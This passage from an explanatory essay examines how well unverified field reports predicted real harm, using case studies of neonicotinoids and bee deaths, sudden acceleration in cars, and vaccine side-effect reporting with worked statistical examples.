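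Lowering the standard of proof is also a poor way to make up for a small experiment. The experimenter with 20 hives in each group would still miss a doubling of deaths more than half the time, even after accepting a 20% false positive rate. A larger experiment can reduce both false positives and missed effects, so the choice between them matters most when a decision cannot wait for more hives to be tested.

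### Restrictions in France and the European Union

In 1999 the French government temporarily banned Gaucho on sunflower seed under the precautionary principle, and in 2004 it did the same for maize. It drew on beekeepers' observations and on follow-up studies by government-affiliated researchers. Those studies found small amounts of systemic insecticide in the pollen and nectar of treated crops and in soil, where it lasted for years and entered later crops. They also found that long exposure impaired bees' foraging and learning and shortened their lives. Bayer disputed Maxim and van der Sluijs's history of the affair, and the European Environment Agency published the exchange under the title *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees*.

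Suryanarayanan and Kleinman (2014), in *Beekeepers' Collective Resistance and the Politics of Pesticide Regulation*, argue that French regulators' more cautious philosophy only partly explains why they acted differently from American ones. The beekeepers in the two countries also protested differently, had different relations with farmers' organisations and dealt with different state structures. How much weight a field report receives can depend on how well the people reporting are organised, which has little to do with whether they are right.

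The European Union acted after new research on small doses appeared in spring 2012. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed three neonicotinoids, imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam, and found high acute risks to bees from some crops and many gaps in the data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 485/2013* (2013) then banned treated seed for crops that attract bees and for most spring-sown cereals, except in greenhouses, because the European Commission could not otherwise exclude a high risk. The Commission also told manufacturers to supply data on long-term colony survival, young bees and pollinators other than honey bees, which covered much of what the older tests had left out.

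In February 2018, EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* confirmed that most uses posed a risk to honey bees and wild bees, though the conclusions varied with the species, the crop and the route of exposure. Three months later, the European Commission banned all outdoor use of clothianidin in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/784*, because the companies had not provided the information it had required and it still could not exclude further risks. It banned outdoor use of the other two insecticides at the same time. These bans put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, much as Kleinman and Suryanarayanan had wanted. The Commission did not need to establish that neonicotinoids had caused the losses beekeepers reported, so the bans are not evidence that they did.

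### What the field experiments found

Critics objected that the 2013 restrictions were based mostly on laboratory studies. Several large field experiments have since tested whole colonies on working farms.

In Sweden, Rundlöf and colleagues (2015) compared 16 fields of spring oilseed rape in eight matched pairs. One field in each pair was sown with seed coated with clothianidin and a second insecticide, and the other with seed without either insecticide. The fields with insecticide-coated seed had fewer wild bees, solitary bees nested less there, and bumblebee colonies grew and reproduced less. Honey bee colonies showed no significant difference.

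Osterman, Wintermantel and colleagues (2019), in *Clothianidin seed-treatment has no detectable negative impact on honeybee colonies*, extended the Swedish experiment to look for slow, cumulative harm. They had placed 96 honey bee colonies at the fields in 2013, six to a field. In 2014 they put out 40 colonies again, and those that had been at clothianidin fields went to clothianidin fields again. The insecticide reached the bees. In 2013, pollen from foragers in treated fields averaged 13.9 nanograms of clothianidin per gram, while pollen from the control fields had no detectable amount. Yet exposed colonies made as much honey as the others and had slightly more adult bees, although the researchers warn that beekeepers' adjustments to the colonies may have exaggerated the second year's gain.

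Between May 2013 and April 2014, 15 of the 48 exposed colonies died, compared with 13 of the 48 unexposed ones. Even if every colony counts as independent, these results are consistent with anything from a fall in deaths of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 22. The experiment is strong evidence that clothianidin alone does not kill most colonies exposed in this way, but it could easily have missed a moderate increase in deaths. The researchers also treated the colonies against mites and describe the disease pressure as moderate, so sicker colonies might have fared worse.

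Woodcock, Bullock and colleagues (2017), in *Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees*, ran a larger experiment with funding from two manufacturers, Syngenta and Bayer. They assigned 33 sites in Hungary, Germany and the UK at random to oilseed rape with clothianidin, with thiamethoxam or with no neonicotinoid. The honey bee results differed by country:

| Country | Sites | Honey bee colonies after the winter |
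|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 12 | 24% fewer workers with clothianidin; no significant effect of thiamethoxam |
| Germany | 9 | No effect of either insecticide |
| UK | 12 | Too many hives died in all groups for a formal analysis |

While the crop was in flower, exposed colonies did worse than the controls on some measures in Hungary and the UK, but better in Germany. Neither insecticide significantly changed the chance that a hive survived the winter.

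Exposure alone does not explain why harm to honey bees appeared in Hungary and not in Sweden, because residues in the three-country experiment rarely exceeded 1.5 nanograms per gram, far below the Swedish levels. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that the insecticides interact with other conditions, since the Hungarian and British bees fed more on the crop and had more disease. That would fit the beekeepers' account, but a comparison of three countries cannot establish it. The Hungarian result could also be due to chance, because it compares only four clothianidin sites with four controls, and the researchers measured many outcomes.

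A large experiment in Canada had a similar result to the Swedish one. In *A large-scale field study examining effects of exposure to clothianidin seed-treated canola*, Cutler, Scott-Dupree and colleagues (2014) placed colonies in treated and untreated fields in Ontario. They followed the colonies into the next spring and found them vigorous overall. Osterman and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that neonicotinoids make infections more harmful, but say that clear evidence of this in colonies on real farms is lacking.

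The case against neonicotinoids is stronger for wild bees. In the three-country experiment, the seed treatments had no direct effect on how many queens bumblebee colonies produced, but colonies with more neonicotinoid in their nests produced fewer queens. Some of the residue was imidacloprid, which was not applied in the experiment and had probably persisted from earlier farming. Old residues can expose bees at control sites too, so comparing those sites with treated ones can understate the harm.

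Woodcock, Isaac and colleagues (2016), in *Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees*, compared 18 years of records for 62 wild bee species in the UK with the use of neonicotinoids on oilseed rape. Species were more likely to disappear from areas with heavier use, and the association was three times as strong for species that feed on the crop. The records came from both amateur and professional entomologists, according to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides*. Such records cannot rule out every other change in farming as a cause. Blacquière and van der Steen (2017), in *Three years of banning neonicotinoid insecticides based on sub-lethal effects*, argue that declines in bees do not coincide in time with neonicotinoid use. But the Swedish experiment, which compared matched fields, also found harm to wild bees.

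### What is killing honey bee colonies

US commercial beekeepers reported another collapse in January 2025. They had lost more than 60% of their colonies, about 1.7 million, since the previous summer. Lamas and colleagues examined six large operations with severe losses and found high levels of several viruses, which a parasitic mite, *Varroa destructor*, spreads between bees.

When the researchers pooled 50 bees from each colony, virus levels were no higher in weak colonies than in strong ones. But when they tested individual bees, those that were shaking or dying had far more of two strains of deformed wing virus than healthy-looking bees. Virus extracts from three dying bees also killed healthy bees in the laboratory. The researchers note that such impaired behaviour can indicate either disease or pesticide exposure, so a beekeeper cannot identify the cause by watching disoriented bees.

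The researchers screened 39 mites, and all of them carried a genetic marker for resistance to amitraz, the chemical these beekeepers mainly used to control mites. In an earlier regional survey, 66% of mites carried it. Resistance could explain why the mites and their viruses got out of control, but the marker was just as common in surviving colonies as in dead ones, so it cannot explain why some colonies died while neighbouring ones survived. The researchers had no samples from before the collapse and do not rule out that pesticides contributed. Viruses and mites are the best-supported explanation for the 2025 losses, but that does not establish what happened in France in 1994 or in the United States a decade later.

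### Which claims held up

The beekeepers were right that colonies were dying at unusual rates, that systemic insecticides reached bees through pollen and nectar, and that doses too small to kill could still harm individual bees. They were also right that the approval tests had not examined such doses properly. The evidence is mixed on their claim that such doses weaken whole colonies months later, and the support comes mainly from Hungary. The evidence does not support their broadest claim, that neonicotinoids were the main cause of colony collapse. By 2016, according to Suryanarayanan, beekeepers and entomologists more or less agreed that the decline in honey bee health had several interacting causes.

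The reports therefore justified new tests from the start, and the French government was right to commission follow-up research. But testing only what the beekeepers complained about would have missed the best-supported harm, which was to wild bees. Wild bees have no owners to count them and report losses. An evaluator who follows up a field report should also test the effects on those whose harm would otherwise go unreported.

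## Drivers' reports of cars accelerating on their own

Thousands of American drivers have told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that their cars accelerated on their own, often while they were pressing the brake. These drivers experienced the events firsthand, but investigators who could check their accounts usually concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Some of the cars did have dangerous faults, however, and experts still dispute whether software caused some of the crashes.

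### The Audi 5000 and the 1989 study

In 1986, reports spread that the Audi 5000 sometimes surged forward by itself. Time's *Autos Too Fast for Comfort* put the alleged toll at more than 1,300 accidents, five deaths and 441 injuries. In October 1988, NHTSA calculated that owners had filed 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 per 100,000 for all cars. Publicity had probably raised the Audi rate by then, because the television programme *60 Minutes* had featured the car nearly two years earlier. Both rates appear in the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, a chapter of a 2012 National Research Council study.

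A twentyfold difference still needed explaining, and NHTSA commissioned two studies from a government research centre, one on the Audi and one on sudden acceleration in general. The general study, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), covered ten models, most with above-average complaint rates. It focused on incidents that began at a standstill or very low speed and in which the brakes seemed to fail. For the car to be at fault in such an incident, the throttle would have to open and the brakes fail at the same moment, and both then return to normal without leaving a trace.

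Pollard and Sussman found no way for the cars to accelerate on their own. Laboratory tests of cruise controls under extreme temperatures, unstable power supplies and electromagnetic interference produced no failure that could explain the incidents. Only a handful of the thousands of cars reported to NHTSA showed physical evidence of brake failure.

In brake tests with the throttle held wide open, every car took longer to stop, and in three of the cars a weaker driver could not have pressed the pedal hard enough to stop in the shortest possible distance. But a car that has only just begun to move is still going slowly, and other tests indicated that the brakes would stop it quickly even if the driver applied them slightly late.

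Pollard and Sussman concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both pedals at once. They also found that all the high-complaint cars whose pedals they measured had designs that made this mistake more likely, such as pedals that were close together or felt alike, although some cars with similar pedals had ordinary complaint rates. Some Audis also had a faulty idle control that could make the car surge for up to two seconds. The surge was much too weak to match the drivers' descriptions, but experiments showed that it could startle some people into pressing the wrong pedal. A driver who did this would have been right that the car first moved on its own, even though pressing the wrong pedal caused the acceleration that followed.

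The spread of shift locks later supported this conclusion. A shift lock keeps an automatic car in park until the driver presses the brake. It doesn't change the engine or the brakes, so it should have made little difference to drivers who were already pressing the brake when their cars surged. Yet according to the National Academies, reports of unintended acceleration in parking lots and driveways fell substantially in the 1990s as manufacturers fitted the device.

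### Why the wrong pedal feels like brake failure

Drivers rarely look at their feet, so a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake remembers deciding to brake and pushing the pedal. The car surges at the moment the driver believes the braking began, which is how many drivers describe it. The natural response is to push harder, which makes the car go faster. Pedals that feel alike make the mistake harder to notice. Most of these incidents are over within seconds, and a powerful car leaves less time to correct the mistake.

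An honest driver would therefore give much the same account whether the brakes had failed or their foot had missed the brake pedal, so their sincerity has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for deciding between the two. But according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), a driver who claims in good faith to have braked was very probably pressing a pedal. To find out which one, investigators need a record that does not depend on the driver's memory.

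### Trapped and sticking pedals in Toyotas

Toyota introduced electronic throttle control in the Camry with the 2002 model. Sensors in the accelerator pedal signal a computer, which opens the throttle, whereas older cars used a cable. Between 2003 and 2009, owners repeatedly petitioned NHTSA to investigate sudden acceleration in Toyotas, and several blamed the electronics. None of the resulting investigations led to a recall.

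In 2007, NHTSA opened an investigation of its own based on only five complaints, because they described a different problem. These drivers said they had pressed the accelerator on purpose, to overtake or join a highway, and the car kept accelerating after they let go. Some travelled for miles at high speed. Investigators found that an unsecured rubber floor mat could slide under the pedal and hold it down.

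These drivers were also right that their brakes were ineffective. With the throttle wide open, pumping the brake pedal uses up the vacuum that helps the driver press it, and long braking at high speed overheats the brakes. The same complaint was therefore credible from a driver on a highway but implausible from one in a parking space.

NHTSA also surveyed more than 1,800 owners of one affected model, the Lexus ES 350. About 600 replied, and 35 of them reported that a mat had interfered with the pedal. That is about 2% of everyone surveyed, even if no other owner had the problem. The survey is a far better guide to how common the problem was than five complaints are.

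Toyota recalled the mats, but in August 2009 a Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing four people. The fire after the crash fused the accelerator pedal to a mat made for a different model. Three days earlier, another customer had borrowed the same car from the dealer and complained that the mat had trapped the pedal. Because that customer had freed the pedal and knew the cause, the complaint was more useful than hundreds of reports from drivers who could only guess.

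Toyota then recalled 3.8 million vehicles in October 2009 to alter the pedals, and added 1.1 million in January 2010. That January it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them included in the other recall, because friction inside the pedal could make it stick. NHTSA had learned of the sticking pedals mainly from Toyota's own field reports. By early 2011 it had identified only one consumer complaint that it believed involved the fault, so an evaluator who waited for many complaints would have missed it.

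### How publicity changed the number of complaints

The recalls, the San Diego crash and a series of congressional hearings brought intense news coverage. NHTSA compared complaints about Toyotas before and after the October 2009 recall, using records from January 2000 to March 2010.

| Measure | Before the recall | After the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all complaints of unintended acceleration | 29%, over nearly ten years | 71%, in about five months |
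| Complaints about fatal incidents | 11, over nearly ten years | 39, in about five months |

Complaints arrived at roughly 50 times the earlier monthly rate, and complaints about deaths at roughly 80 times their earlier rate. Half of the 39 newly reported fatal incidents were more than two years old. Of the 75 fatal incidents on file by the end of 2010, 22 involved cars without electronic throttles, so those incidents could not support the theory that the electronics were to blame.

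Old incidents explain only part of the rise. Over the decade, people filed 64% of complaints of all kinds within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of complaints about unintended acceleration were that recent, but the total had grown so much that these figures imply about a thirtyfold rise in complaints about recent incidents. Cars already on the road are very unlikely to have become 30 times more dangerous in a few months, and complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose too. Most of the increase was probably stimulated reporting, although the figures don't distinguish people who finally reported real faults from people who misread ordinary events.

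Publicity also increased the number of complaints. In March 2004, NHTSA opened an investigation into Toyota's electronic throttles, and the news coverage prompted a spike in complaints, some about cars without electronic throttles. Four later petitions cited the number of complaints as evidence of a defect, although earlier publicity had prompted some of those complaints. Coverage of the petitions then brought in more.

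### What the crash recorders showed

Many newer cars contain an event data recorder, which stores the car's speed and the driver's use of the pedals in the seconds before a crash. In 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 crashed Toyotas in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It checked the recorders against track tests and physical evidence from the crashes. Six cars had no usable data, and 12 crashes did not involve unintended acceleration. Of the other 40, a floor mat had caused one, and NHTSA judged pedal error the most likely cause of the remaining 39. In 29 of those 39 crashes the driver had not touched the brake, and in six more the driver had braked only in the last second or so.

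An accelerator reading alone could mislead, because some electronic faults could imitate the signal of a pressed pedal. But the recorders also stored the state of the brake light switch, and such a fault would not make a pressed brake look unpressed. The recorder data are therefore strong evidence about the typical case, but weaker evidence about rare ones. Even if the 40 crashes had been a random sample, finding no electronic failure among them would be compatible with electronics causing up to about 7% of such crashes. NHTSA instead chose crashes that were likely to have recorder data.

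### NASA's review and the Bookout verdict

NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers to look for rare electronic failures. They found two ways a Camry's electronics could in theory open the throttle wide. One was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a pressed pedal. The other was a software failure that the car's safety checks did not detect.

NASA had a good argument against sensor faults as the cause. Two faults would both have to fall within narrow limits to escape detection, so for every pair that did, many single faults should have triggered a warning and led to a repair. Yet NASA found fewer such repairs than reports of powerful acceleration. It also examined a pedal in which a "tin whisker", a hair-like metal crystal, caused a short circuit. Drivers with this fault said the pedal did nothing at first and then made the car jerk forward, but they could stop the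 acceleration by releasing the pedal, and their brakes worked. These accounts did not resemble the typical complaint.

The argument does not cover software, because a software failure might leave neither a stored fault code nor a damaged part. NASA analysed the code of a 2005 Camry and found no place where one corrupted value in memory would cause unintended acceleration. But it warned that no practical amount of testing could guarantee fault-free software, and that the way Toyota had organised the code made it harder to analyse. It also wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog of the lawyer Emison (2011), that a lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less careful, declaring that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's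 Electronic Throttle Control System*.

In October 2013, however, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable in Bookout v. Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Jean Bookout had lost control of her 2005 Camry while leaving a highway, and her passenger died. Toyota blamed driver error. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the program that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open, and that the safety checks would not reliably catch the failure. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

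Barr's testimony supports the claim that the software could fail in this way, and the jury found that a defect more likely than not caused one crash. Neither shows how often such failures happened. Such failures could hardly account for most complaints, since an open throttle does not explain why working brakes would fail to hold a slow-moving car. Whether software caused a small share of the crashes remains disputed. The dispute may never be settled, because a corrupted value in working memory disappears when the computer restarts.

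Critics also question how NHTSA reached its conclusions. Responding to the two agencies' reports, Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out. Allan Kam, a former NHTSA lawyer quoted in ProPublica's *Former NHTSA Lawyer Agency Was Skeptical of Sudden Acceleration*, thought the 1989 study had left investigators with an "institutional bias" against drivers' complaints. This was a real risk because NHTSA used the study's criteria to sort complaints. It attributed those with a low starting speed and immediate brake failure to pedal error, so an electronic fault with the same symptoms would have received the same label. The crash recorders were valuable partly because they provided independent evidence for checking that label.

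### What complaints can and cannot find

In its 2012 study, the National Academies concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's electronics. It also judged that complaints had been good enough to reveal an increase in powerful unintended acceleration, to distinguish it from typical pedal errors and to help identify floor mats as a cause. Warranty records could not have done this, because a trapped pedal leaves no broken part to replace.

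The content of the complaints was more useful than the number. Of the complaints about 2007–2010 Camrys, 23% described acceleration at road speed that continued after the driver released the pedal, compared with 3% for 2002–2006 Camrys. Publicity can increase complaints of every kind, but it less easily explains why owners of one generation of the car reported this problem more often.

Complaints were much less useful for measuring how common the problem was or establishing its cause. NHTSA's form had no category for unintended acceleration, so analysts searched 426,911 complaints for keywords and read the 19,269 that matched. They found 9,701 relevant complaints about recent models, but only 5,512 of these had enough detail to show how the incident began. The National Academies accepted NHTSA's reasons for attributing many of these to pedal error, but said investigators should still ask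 whether the car's design had contributed to the error.

### Petitions about Tesla cars

NHTSA has since rejected three petitions to recall Teslas over sudden acceleration. The first cited 232 complaints. NHTSA investigators reviewed data from 118 crashes (*ODI Resume*, 2021). In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90% there was no braking, and in the rest it began less than a second before impact.

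One driver recalled being stopped in front of a garage, waiting for the door to open, when the car surged. Video showed that the car never stopped, and the car's log showed the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second. The log also showed late braking that the event data recorder did not record, so even good instruments need to be checked against each other.

Another petition, filed in 2023, argued that heavy demands on the cars' 12-volt electrical supply could cause the surges. NHTSA found no basis for the theory and closed the petition on 4 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Rejects Petition to Recall 2.2 Million Teslas Over Sudden-Acceleration Claims*).

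In the remaining petition, Costas Lakafossis accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but blamed the design of the car. Teslas slow down when the driver releases the accelerator, so drivers can go for long periods without using the brake. He argued that this makes mistakes more likely. NHTSA rejected the petition in March 2026 because, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026), most makers of electric cars use similar controls, only a handful of collisions were potentially relevant, and in those the cars had responded correctly to their drivers.

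That last reason does not rebut Lakafossis, because he described a car that responds correctly to the wrong pedal. The popularity of a design does not show that it is safe, either. A better test would compare how often drivers press the wrong pedal in similar cars with and without this kind of control, adjusted for distance driven and how long each driver has had the car. Time with the car matters because about half the crashes in the 2021 review happened within six months of the driver starting to use it.

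## Reports of vaccine side effects

Drug regulators have collected unverified reports for decades and have formal methods for deciding which to pursue. Reports about vaccines have revealed a sometimes fatal side effect that trials had missed, and have led to research that confirmed a mild one. People have also used these reports to support false claims.

### How a report becomes a finding

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes reports from patients, relatives, health professionals and manufacturers. VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*. The UK's Yellow Card scheme, which dates from 1964 and also covers other medicines, likewise accepts reports based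 only on suspicion. This is deliberate, because a regulator that rejected implausible reports would lose the ones about unknown side effects.

Some people who file reports don't suspect the vaccine. The emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines required providers to report every death after vaccination, whatever they thought had caused it, according to an FDA staff review that Senator Ron Johnson (2026) released.

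Investigators then request medical records, death certificates and autopsy reports for the serious cases, and analysts look for events that people report unusually often. If they find a signal, they check it in data that also include people who reported nothing. *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*, a FactCheck.org article, gives the example of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the records of US health care organisations. A signal usually becomes a finding at this stage, when researchers can compare vaccinated people with a suitable control group.

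### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts who don't know how many people received a product can still compare its reports with those for other products. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a product's reports that mention an event, divided by the same share for all other products:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here is an invented example for facial paralysis.

| | Reports of facial paralysis | Other reports | Total |
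|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 20 (a) | 1,980 (b) | 2,000 |
| Other vaccines | 200 (c) | 99,800 (d) | 100,000 |

Paralysis makes up 1% of the reports for the new vaccine and 0.2% of the rest, so the PRR is 5. To find the 95% confidence interval, an analyst multiplies and divides the PRR by e^(1.96s), where s = √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d)). Here s is about 0.23, so the interval runs from 3.2 to 7.9.

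*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, the lower limit is above 1 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The example easily meets all four criteria. The UK regulator applies the PRR to Yellow Card reports, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

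The PRR can change even when nobody's risk has changed. If news coverage leads 8,000 more people to report sore arms after the new vaccine, the 20 reports of paralysis become 0.2% of 10,000 and the PRR falls to 1. Publicity about paralysis itself would raise the PRR, much as publicity increased complaints about Toyotas. Reports about another product can also hide a signal, which is called masking. Suppose instead that a second vaccine also causes paralysis and brings in 20,000 reports, 1,000 of which mention paralysis. Paralysis then makes up 1% of the comparison reports (1,200 of 120,000), and the first vaccine's PRR again falls to 1.

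The choice of comparison matters too. People who take heart drugs already have heart disease, so reports about those drugs will mention heart attacks more often than reports about skin creams do. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tries to reduce this bias by comparing drugs within the same therapeutic area.

Chance also produces false signals. An analyst who checks 10,000 unrelated pairs of products and events should expect about 250 to have a confidence interval entirely above 1. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of 21 years of VAERS reports, therefore counted a signal only when four statistical methods agreed. This removes some of the chance signals but not the biases, because all four methods use the same reports.

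The PRR is a ratio of reports, not risks. Global Vaccine Data Network's *VAERS misuse* describes how social media users turned a VAERS study into claims of a "112,000% increase in brain clots".

### Observed versus expected cases

When analysts do know how many people received a vaccine, they can estimate how many cases would have occurred without it:

expected cases = people vaccinated × background rate × length of follow-up

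They then compare this number with the cases they observed. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia*, a study of health records, found 31 more clots in the lungs than expected among about 2 million people who had received a first Pfizer dose. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.25, which implies about 155 observed and 124 expected. The 95% interval was 1.07 to 1.46, and the researchers called the result a potential signal.

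Under-reporting can hide such an excess. If the researchers had relied on voluntary reports and people had reported only half of the 155 cases, the ratio would have been about 0.6 and the vaccine would have appeared to prevent clots. Analysts can partly compensate by counting every report of an event, even if the diagnosis is uncertain. *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by industry authors, describes this as a conservative approach to signal detection.

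The background rate can mislead in either direction. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2*, a UK study, took its background rates from 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic. In Catalonia, people with COVID-19 had clots in their veins at about ten times the background rate. Researchers who compare clot rates after vaccination with pre-pandemic rates can therefore blame a vaccine for clots that infections caused.

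Vaccinated people may also differ from the general population. A Scottish study, *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events*, found about 10 more venous clots than expected per 100,000 AstraZeneca doses at ages 16 to 39. But the researchers found no increase across all ages when they compared each patient's risk after vaccination with their risk at other times. One possible explanation is that the UK vaccinated younger adults with medical conditions first, and they were more likely to get clots anyway. In the same study, Pfizer recipients had half the adjusted risk of venous clots. Since the vaccine is unlikely to have prevented half of all clots within four weeks, the two groups probably differed in ways the adjustment missed.

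### Clots after the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines

In March 2021, European doctors began reporting an unusual illness in people who had recently received the AstraZeneca vaccine. The patients had blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and low counts of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. By 22 March, the European Medicines Agency had 86 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, from a region where about 25 million people had received the vaccine. On 7 April, the agency recommended listing the illness as a very rare side effect. Six days later, US agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which uses a similar technology, after six reports of the same illness among 6.8 million doses.

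Six reports were enough because doctors had described the illness precisely. Suppose 15 in a million adults develop a clot in these brain veins each year. Among 6.8 million people, about four would develop one by coincidence in any two weeks, and the chance of six or more would be about 20%. But if only one in ten of those patients also has low platelets, the expected number of cases with both conditions is about 0.4, and the chance of six or more is about four in a million. An analyst who counted all brain clots together could have missed the signal.

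Researchers soon confirmed the link in other ways. Greinacher and colleagues (2021) found antibodies in the patients' blood that activated platelets, which explained how the vaccine could cause clots and low platelets together. Pottegård and colleagues (2021) used hospital registers to follow 281,264 people in Denmark and Norway for 28 days after an AstraZeneca dose, so their counts did not depend on anyone choosing to report a case. They found 59 venous clots when they expected 30, including seven in the brain when they expected 0.3.

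See and colleagues (2022) reviewed US reports up to August 2021 and counted 3.8 cases of clots with low platelets per million Johnson & Johnson doses, compared with fewer than 0.01 per million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Publicity about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine may have inflated the difference but could hardly explain a ratio of more than 400.

About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Johnson & Johnson's main trial. At a rate of 3.8 cases per million, the trial had about an 8% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance would have required about 780,000 vaccinated volunteers. The trial did record one vaccinated volunteer with a clot in the brain, but a single case could not show that the vaccine was responsible.

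### Menstrual changes

By September 2021, the Yellow Card scheme had received more than 30,000 reports of menstrual changes after COVID-19 vaccination. The UK regulator said that the number was small given how many women had been vaccinated and how common menstrual problems are, and that the evidence did not suggest a link.

The regulator's facts were correct but provided little evidence against a link. In a later study, about 5% of unvaccinated women had a cycle at least eight days longer or shorter than usual. At that rate, 500,000 of 10 million unvaccinated women would have such a change in a single cycle. Few women report a late period to a drug regulator, so 30,000 reports would be about as likely if the vaccine had no effect on periods as if it delayed them slightly.

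The trials were too small to detect the clots, but they could have settled the question of menstrual changes, since these are common and the trials included thousands of women. The main trials missed the changes because they did not routinely collect data on menstrual cycles.

Edelman and colleagues (2022) used records from a cycle-tracking app to compare 2,403 vaccinated US users with 1,556 unvaccinated ones over six cycles. After adjustment, the cycle in which a woman had her first dose lengthened by 0.64 days more than the corresponding cycle in unvaccinated women, and the cycle of the second dose by 0.79 days more. The number of days of bleeding did not change. Most of the users had recorded their cycles as they happened, so the data depended less on memories that publicity could distort, though women who track their cycles may not be typical.

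The same team then studied 19,622 users in several countries and again found an average delay of less than a day per dose. Women who received both doses within one cycle had a delay of 3.7 days. Cycle lengths returned to normal in the cycle after vaccination.

The women were right that vaccination could affect their periods, though coincidence probably explains many individual reports. Many of the reports were about how heavily women bled, which the app studies didn't measure. In October 2022 the European Medicines Agency recommended adding heavy menstrual bleeding to the listed side effects of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

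### The MMR vaccine and autism

In 1998, Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms whom doctors had referred to a London hospital. The parents of eight said that the behavioural symptoms had begun soon after the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. The average interval was about six days.

Such timing is weak evidence because toddlers receive MMR at about the age when parents start to notice signs of autism. Suppose doctors vaccinate 600,000 toddlers in a year, 1% of them are autistic, and their parents are equally likely to first notice signs on any day in the two years after vaccination. About 115 families will then notice the first signs within two weeks of the vaccination by coincidence. A clinic that attracts those families can easily collect eight such accounts.

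Publicity also changed what parents remembered. Andrews and colleagues (2002) studied autistic children who had lost skills. Parents whose child was diagnosed after the publicity about MMR were more likely to date the onset to shortly after vaccination than parents whose child was diagnosed before it.

Two Danish studies tested whether the MMR vaccine raises the risk of autism by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children in national registers. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed 537,303 children, 82% of whom had received MMR. Vaccinated children had 0.92 times the risk of autism of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children born later, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. The risk ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.02. Since about 1% of the children received a diagnosis, the upper limit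 of 1.02 corresponds to about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 vaccinated children.

Neither study assigned vaccination at random, so another difference between the groups could in principle have hidden a small harm. Hviid and colleagues checked for such a harm in children with autistic siblings, who have a higher risk of autism, and found no increase there either. If the parents' accounts were correct, diagnoses would be expected to cluster in the period after vaccination, but the researchers found no such cluster.

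The 1998 paper was unreliable even as a record of what parents had reported. The Lancet retracted it in 2010, and the journalist Brian Deer (2011) showed in the BMJ that it had misreported the children's histories. He also found that campaigners against MMR had helped recruit patients, so the reports weren't independent.

### Patients and professionals as reporters

The Yellow Card scheme originally took reports only from professionals, and opened to patients nationally in 2005. Avery and colleagues (2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from professionals, all submitted in the two years after the change. Patients listed more suspected reactions per report (a median of three versus two) and more often described how the reactions affected their lives. Professionals' reports more often involved a hospital admission or a death.

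When Avery and colleagues added the patients' reports to the professionals', they found signals of 47 serious reactions that the drugs' official product information did not mention. Combining the reports also removed some signals that had appeared in the professionals' reports alone, but fewer than it added. A regulator can avoid losing these signals by analysing the two groups separately as well as together.

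Patients can also describe experiences that professionals summarise badly. Medawar and Herxheimer (2003) compared professionals' Yellow Cards about the antidepressant paroxetine with 1,374 emails that viewers sent to the BBC after a documentary about it. The viewers described withdrawal symptoms such as electric-shock sensations in the head, which the official records often described only in vague terms. Because the documentary prompted the emails, they were useful for learning what withdrawal felt like but not how often it happened.

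### Deaths in VAERS as evidence of cause

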